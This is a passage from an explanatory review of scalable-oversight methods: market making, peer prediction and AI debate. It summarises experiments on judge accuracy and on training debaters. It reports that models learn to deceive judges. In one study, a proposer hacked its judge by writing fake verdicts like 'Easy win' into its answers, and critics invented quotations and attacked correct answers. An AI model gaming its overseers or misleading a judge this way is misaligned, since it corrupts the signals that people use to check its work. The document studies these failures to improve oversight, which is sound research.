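The predictor's loss depends on how far its forecasts were from the final opinion, while the adversary's reward depends on how far each argument moved the predictor. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

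Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and the predictor forecasts that the judge will end up 40 percent confident that it is. The adversary produces a favourable inspection report, and the forecast rises to 70 percent. The adversary then points out that the inspectors never looked at one of the supports, and the forecast falls to 45 percent. No further argument changes it, and the judge ends up at 45 percent. A well-trained predictor would have forecast 45 percent at the start, because it would have accounted for both arguments.

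The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, in which Hubinger's predictor sets the price and the adversary is the trader. A share in "yes" pays 1 dollar if the answer is yes. If a share costs 40 cents and the trader can raise the probability to 60 percent, buying "yes" gives an expected return of 50 percent. If the trader can instead lower the probability to 20 percent, buying "no" at 60 cents gives an expected return of 33 percent, because the share becomes worth 80 cents. The trader can profit from moving the price in either direction, so a price that has stopped moving already reflects everything the trader could do.

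Like Hudson's scheme, market making scores a forecast against an event, but the event is the judge's opinion after hearing the arguments. An accurate predictor therefore reports what the judge would believe, which may be false. Hubinger acknowledges that market making shares this problem with debate, since a false argument might convince the judge more than any true one. He sees an advantage on open-ended questions, because a debate covers only the two answers the debaters chose, while market making's adversary can argue for any answer that might persuade the judge.

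The scheme also requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each tries to do well only on the current step. An adversary that planned ahead might release its information in small pieces to earn more in total. The same problem led Paul Christiano to reject Katja Grace's earlier idea of paying a liar whenever its information changes the buyer's mind. Debaters, too, must not plan beyond a single debate. Hubinger suspects it is easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than whether its plans stop at the end of a debate.

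To discourage lies, Hubinger would attach to each argument a copy of the adversary that wrote it. On the next step, the adversary can question this copy to look for contradictions. Exposing a lie moves the forecast back, which earns the adversary a reward. The adversary can also earn a second reward by supplying context it left out, which addresses the missing context in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example.

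Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions by rewarding information for the value it adds. They also study markets in which a buyer can get advice about which information to buy, and show that the buyer should not forget this advice afterwards. Suppose a diner can choose raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller says that legumes are toxic, another that rice is unhealthy, and a third that boiling removes the toxins. If the diner uses the third statement only to decide which of the others to buy, and then forgets it, the best the diner can do is choose rice, although boiled legumes would be better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say their method for training AI models is still imperfect.

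### Objections to market making

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making can settle far fewer questions than debate. Suppose the judge has to find the sum of 1,000 numbers but can add only two at a time. A debate would take about ten steps because each step halves the list, as in the prime-counting game. In market making, the judge has to reach the total from the arguments alone, which takes 999 additions.

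Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own forecasts for the two halves of the list, so the judge would only have to add those two forecasts. If the predictor is always right about shorter lists, it must also be right about longer ones, because the adversary could expose any error. Hubinger argued that in theory this would let market making settle any question that a computer can answer at all.

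But the judge would then be relying on forecasts that might be wrong. The adversary could support 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, and support 2 + 5 = 8 by citing its forecast that 8 − 5 = 2. When the question is a sum, the judge can insist that each step refer to a shorter list, but in policy or ethics it may be unclear which of two questions is simpler. A debater can at least point out a circular argument if the whole circle fits in the debate.

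The commenter also doubted that the forecasts would stabilize. In one example, the judge can inspect a long row of coins only one at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary always revealed every coin, the predictor would learn to forecast the true total from the start, and the adversary would get no reward. If it reveals a random coin each time, the predictor cannot anticipate the choice, and every coin moves the judge's estimate by half a head. The adversary therefore has a reason to stay unpredictable. Hubinger replied that an adversary that accounts for how the predictor will adapt is not myopic in the required sense. The commenter did not think the training would reliably produce an adversary that ignored the predictor's adaptation.

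Experiments have not yet resolved these disagreements. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) showed that openly available language models could play the two roles, but Holmes did not train them. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applied market making to groups of language models and presented it as an alternative to debate.

### Peer prediction: scoring answers against each other

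Peer prediction rewards a model if its answer helps predict what other models answer, and uses neither a judge's verdict nor an observed outcome. Economists developed the method to get honest reports from people when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Each round has three roles. The source is the model under evaluation, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a model, often much weaker, that tries to predict the target's answer. The source's score is

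ln(probability of the target's answer after reading the source's) − ln(probability before reading it).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 10 to 40 percent, the source scores ln 4 = 1.39. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 5 percent, the source scores −0.69. The participants take turns as source and target, and the expert can earn a logarithmic score for accurate probabilities.

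The method assumes that a well-informed answer is more useful for predicting other answers than a poorly informed one. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong solution is little help in guessing the right one. The expert does not have to know which answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher expected reward. But another equilibrium can give the same reward. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts expected this, the answers would carry the same information and earn the same scores. The theorem also assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how their answers are related. This is weaker than Hudson's assumption that all predictors know the true probabilities, because each participant can still have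 its own private answer.

A second theorem drops the shared beliefs but requires many participants and experts drawn from the same population. The number of each must be at least

(16 × V ÷ ε) × ln(V ÷ ε + A ÷ δ),

where V measures how strongly answers are related and how much the models' beliefs differ, ε is the most that a model could still gain by lying, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With V at 5, ε at 0.1, four possible answers and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 3,900 participants and as many experts. The experiments used only a few of each, so their results need some other explanation.

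### Peer prediction compared with a model judge

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained a model with eight billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from a judge with seven billion parameters. The same training had little effect on models that had not first learned to deceive, so it seems to have restored lost truthfulness without teaching the model much that was new.

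Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. A model judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The result was the same with the misleading question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had produced through ordinary training on human preferences, so the pattern does not depend on telling models to lie.

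A weak expert may work better because it depends more on the source. Since it cannot solve the problem itself, an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot. An expert that can solve the problem learns little from anyone's answer, so honest and deceptive sources get similar scores.

This also means that a stronger expert can make the method fail. In one comparison, peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had seven billion. Ratings from a seven-billion-parameter model judge had a correlation of 0.24. The pattern is not completely regular. When experts compared an honest and a deceptive copy of one seven-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 80 percent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but on only 44 percent with a three-billion-parameter one. Qiu and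 colleagues recommend testing possible experts on some questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

A model's score also depends on how many of the other participants are deceptive. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when they were in the minority, but higher when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

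Peer prediction worked best in subjects that require structured reasoning. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, which would bring them closer to the theorem's assumption. But if all the models believe the same falsehood, the method rewards them for repeating it, because doing so helps to predict the others' answers.

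## Do judges reach truer verdicts after a debate?

Every reward in a debate depends on the judge's verdict, so it matters how often that verdict is right. The simplest test is to have people or ordinary language models argue before a judge, then check the verdicts against known answers. The debaters in these experiments are not trained on the verdicts with reinforcement learning, so the results show only whether judges can make use of a debate.

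Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time after reading debates. Whether that is good depends on how often the judge would have been right otherwise. Some researchers compare debate with the judge's unaided answers. Others compare it with consultancy, where a single consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Debate can also be compared with open consultancy, where the consultant defends whichever answer it would give itself. The same debates can seem to help the judge under one of these comparisons but not under another.

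### When only the debaters can read the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions for one or two turns. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates and more practised debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. To support their claims, they could quote up to about 1.8 percent of an average story in each round, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small points deduction for each extra round.

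In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model prompted to predict the judge's preferences picked the most persuasive one. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges got right.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
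|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time, so debate closed more than half of the accuracy gap between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that could read all of it.

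When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as both debater and consultant, debate had no advantage. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing and deceiving, or that their prompts did not bring out those skills. Later success with a newer version of GPT-4 and carefully selected arguments supports this explanation.

Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the results of Khan and colleagues suggest that judges did even better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds did not help. If so, the debaters helped mainly by finding passages that favoured their own side, which is useful but weak evidence that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent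 a different story.

### When the judge sees everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine tasks, with 128 questions for each. In three, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The paper includes these six because a judge supervising a very capable model may have all the relevant information and still not understand it. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the researchers compared four models as judges.

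Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it did not always beat the judges' unaided answers. When the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all of them did better if they read the article themselves. On the text questions where the judge saw everything, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

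The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the refutation.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when judges do use such help. They used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A proposer answered each problem and argued for its answer. A critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its own assessment, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

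A judge can look accurate just by approving everything, so they scored judges by a measure called macro-F1. For right answers, let P be the share of approved answers that are right, and R the share of right answers that the judge approves. Then

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

The same formula, applied to rejections, gives a score for wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all 100 is 70 percent accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

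The table shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was after debate than after open consultancy. For the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the last two columns give the share in which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
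| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. The size of the effect depends partly on the prompt's wording, since a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

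Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judges also checked much less once the critic had spoken, and tended to summarize its objection as if it were testimony. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show how much each one matters by itself.

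In these results, the success of debate depended on whether the critic was better at checking answers than the judge was. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at finding them, including the two in the pairings where debate failed, so finding it easier to check than to produce an answer was not enough.

Where debate worked, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. One critique was enough for this, since leaving out the rebuttals changed only 1 to 6 percent of the verdicts and had no measurable effect on the judges' scores.

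In these three pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's assessment. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might mislead, but the critics in this experiment had no reward for misleading.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who already knows the answer can be right after a debate without having learned anything from it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore asked judges for their answers both before and after the debate. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, while GPT-4o argued using relevant sources.

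Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, whereas accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent with a consultant but was 71.1 percent after debates. About half of debate's 15-point lead in this group therefore came from the fall in accuracy under consultancy. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the difference between their final scores was not significant.

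*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger study from October 2026, with 507 human participants. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Each person in the debate group answered a question, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

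The study's language-model judges followed the same procedure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people and from models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
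| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored far higher than people after the debate, but people had improved on their scores from before it, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to gain but could still be misled.

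The improvement among people in the debate group may also partly reflect their low starting score. They went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while the consultancy group went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Tossing coins would have brought the debate group to 50 percent, a little over half of its improvement. The final gap of 8.8 percentage points between the groups is a more cautious measure of debate's advantage.

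People who read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

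The researchers also instructed some models to hold false beliefs, to see whether a debate would correct them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. But the researchers had also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The models may have weighed these two instructions differently, so the results are only weak evidence about how debate changes a model's real beliefs.

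Rahman and colleagues had more success with models that played people with particular backgrounds and views on COVID-19. After debates, these models were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for models without such roles and 70.1 percent for people. But these are final scores, so they partly reflect what the models knew before the debates.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

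Most of these debates required each side to defend its answer to the end. Jiang, Chen and colleagues removed this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then a weaker model reads the whole discussion and gives a final answer.

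The researchers tested this on 620 cases from very difficult multiple-choice exams. In each case, exactly one of the two models started with the right answer. The table shows the judges' average accuracy and the accuracy of the better model by itself, both in percent.

| Pair of models | Judge unaided | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
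| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Both pairs | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50 percent. Judges did better when each model explained its answer separately than when the models debated. Always accepting the better model's answer would have been more accurate than disagreement resolution for the first pair and slightly less accurate for the second. However, a supervisor would need some known answers to tell which model was better.

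The judge also had little influence on disagreement resolution. The models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in more than 99 percent of the cases the researchers analysed. The method therefore does little to protect a supervisor when both models settle on a false answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that dishonest models would make the method vulnerable.

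Disagreement resolution lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think that strong judges can learn from the conflict between the debaters, while weak judges find it easier to confirm an agreed answer. This fits the judges' habit of accepting whatever the models agree on, which leaves a stronger judge almost nothing to add once the models agree.

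### What happens as the models improve

Developers would need debate most for models more capable than their judges, so the trend in judges' accuracy as debaters improve matters as well as their current accuracy. Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different strengths using Elo ratings, which estimate a debater's skill from its wins and losses. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Stronger debaters had a bigger advantage when arguing for the truth, so selecting arguments for persuasiveness helped the honest side more.

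The benefit of stronger debaters may depend on the task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the judge could not see the article, but made little difference when the judge saw everything.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also varied the judges in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Models debated 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the researchers compared each model's debating skill with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking. On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at getting a judge to accept a false answer, because their opponents were as capable as they were.

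Engels and colleagues then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised model ranked 400 points above its supervisor, allowing for a chain of increasingly capable models, each supervising the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and 9.4 to 13.5 percent for three other tests, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a program. The debate estimate is barely above chance, since a judge can decide half of all debates correctly by tossing a coin, while random play almost never succeeds in the other tests. It also extrapolates beyond the data, because the most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart.

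### How the comparison changes the result

The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much depends on the consultant. Combining their results for judges who initially agreed and disagreed with the consultant, judges were right about 84 percent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37 percent of the time when it did not. If a consultant defends the truth in a share r of cases, the judges' accuracy should be roughly

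0.84 × r + 0.37 × (1 − r).

When r is 0.5, as in the experiment, judges' accuracy with consultancy comes to about 60 percent, well below the 70 percent they achieved with debate. If r were 0.7, consultancy would match debate, and if r were 0.9, it would reach 79 percent, so the same debates would look worse than a single adviser.

Real models can exceed that threshold. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right side on 88 percent of questions with an article to read, 84 percent of other text questions and 71 percent of questions with images. On the questions with an article, judges were indeed more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater chose its side and the other had to oppose it. The formula somewhat overstates the accuracy of consultancy, because a model tends to make its mistakes on harder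 questions, where the judge is also less likely to notice them.

However, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge's verdicts would make good training rewards. Suppose a model is right 84 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The verdicts are then correct 77 percent of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1), but they reward wrong answers as often as right ones. Judges in open consultancy came close to this, believing the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than those in open consultancy when the first debater had chosen the right answer but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one, which can make their verdicts more useful for training.

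The three successes that Elasky and colleagues found are more informative than a win over ordinary consultancy, because their proposer defended its own answers and a judge earned no credit on their measure for approving everything.

The studies agree better when we account for what each one compared. Debate helped most when the debaters could give the judge evidence it lacked and could check, such as a quotation from an unseen story or an input that breaks a program. People judging claims about unfamiliar technology were in a similar position, though nobody had hidden anything from them. Models that already knew the answers had less to gain, and the weakest models often could not follow the arguments. GPT-5.2 is an exception because it improved on questions it could already mostly answer.

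Practice may also explain part of the difference between people and models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests that models may judge debates poorly because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. If so, training a model to judge debates might improve its verdicts without making it any better at answering the questions on its own.

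## What do models learn when they are trained to win?

The debaters in the previous section followed a prompt or, at most, submitted the most persuasive of several drafts. Training changes the model itself, until it normally argues in whatever way wins verdicts. It could learn to find better evidence and give sounder answers, or to bluster. Few studies have trained debaters, and their results conflict.

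### Early training on hidden stories

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained copies of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. In the company's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote only an opening statement and never saw its rival's. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for its rival's. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the right answers to 1,586 questions.

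On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that had the same training but was given no arguments stayed at about 67 percent, so the first judge had learned to make better use of the debates. The debaters also became more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The gain therefore came from training the judge, which is possible only where someone knows the answers.

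Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a gain from training the debaters. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had first trained on verdicts from earlier debates and then left unchanged. The debater, a model with eight billion parameters, wrote two versions of a speech, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in its answer after each. If those confidences were r₁ and r₂, they trained the model to prefer the first version with probability

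1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (r₁ − r₂))).

With confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, the target is about 80 percent.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate when hearing them. The debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first.

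The debaters' new skill also carried over when the judge was GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Its verdicts ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the training judge's did, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuades the training judge in particular.

Refutation contributed little to this result. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after debates and 75 percent after reading two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. The result is therefore weak evidence that lies are hard to defend against an opponent.

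In both studies, each debater was assigned an answer to defend, so the debaters could learn to argue better but not to give better answers. A developer who wants to use the trained model cares mainly about its answers.

### Training a proposer against a critic

In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the proposer choose its own answer. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen, so it could not learn from its mistakes. The judge alone solved about 66 percent of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass an older one that supervises it.

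The proposer's reward was r, the share of the judge's verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results and to train another copy of the model for comparison, not to train the proposer or critic.

To detect judge hacking, they tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, then

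correlation = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation between being accepted and being right is 0.52. If the proposer then learns to please the judge, and the judge now accepts 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones, the correlation falls to 0.29. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80 to 74 percent, so the problem is much harder to see from accuracy alone.

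| What set the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic thus closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and training on true answers. The comparison is based on four runs with a critic, three without and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

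The later part of training matters more than the two-point difference in the peaks. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily and accuracy dropped after its peak, while with a critic the correlation held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers could locate each peak because they had the true answers. A developer without true answers would not know when to stop training, and would probably end up with a model from well past the peak.

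Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because half of the training went to the critic. The researchers matched each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other to see whether both were still learning. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40 percent. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

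### What each side learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's verdict into its own answers. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its answers contained comments in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. Nearly all did by 60 percent of the way through training.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters afterwards. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The proposer also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws", naming the critic, and called the result an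 "Easy win". The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When the reward depended on the true answers, the model scored much higher on its training problems than on new ones. That gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The model also began to hack the judge sooner when it trained on only a fifth of the problems.

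With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the mathematics. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression, but calculated it at a point the variables could not reach. The critic identified the mistake in a short paragraph, and the judge ruled against the proposer. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution was contradictory, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the claim.

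The critic learned to attack rather than to be honest. One version of its prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack. Its reward favoured this, since a failed attack carried no penalty. It mainly pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which tended to convince the judge, or quibbled over the wording of the problem, which seldom did.

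In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because only the proposer's first answer will be used. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are less happy that it used capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against a "catastrophic" flaw.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

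Rebuttals made almost no difference to the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with untrained debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about those experiments, cautions that rebuttals might still help in training. Kenton and colleagues tested this by letting the proposer answer the critique before the judge ruled, and found no advantage with the ordinary judge.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The proposer hacked this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and adding a reply slowed it further. With both, the proposer's answers became nearly as accurate as they had with the ordinary judge and a critic.

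The arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, while the proposer replied in capital letters and made accusations. But the judge still paid more attention to mathematical details when it saw the proposer's reply. The exchange can therefore improve the training signal even when neither side argues in good faith.

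### Models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the proposer to solve each problem correctly, then hide an error in the solution that would change the final answer. At first it complied, though often clumsily. One response contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

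Peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level with or without a critic, but the judge remained more reliable with one. In a further test, the researchers both weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than an aim a model acquired through training.

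### A critic that knew what to say

The critic's reward levelled off early, so the researchers checked whether it could do better. They froze the proposer and used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. When rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, by either defending or attacking the solution, it improved only slowly.

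So the model could learn to recognise a wrong solution but struggled to convince the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too attached to its first impression. In either case, a more capable critic alone would not make debate work much better, because it would still have to persuade the judge.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

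These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. The proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. The critic also benefits from going second, since it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

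Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

A critic can point out a wrong sign in a hundred words, but that may be too few to explain a subtle error to a judge that has trouble following the proof. A word limit may therefore suppress the objections with which a judge most needs help. Developers also have to find the right limit by trial and error. They would easily notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but without known answers they might not notice one that wins somewhat too often.

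Several alternatives did not work. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the proposer hacked the judge faster than before. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and allowing draws worked no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

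### When the critic attacks right answers

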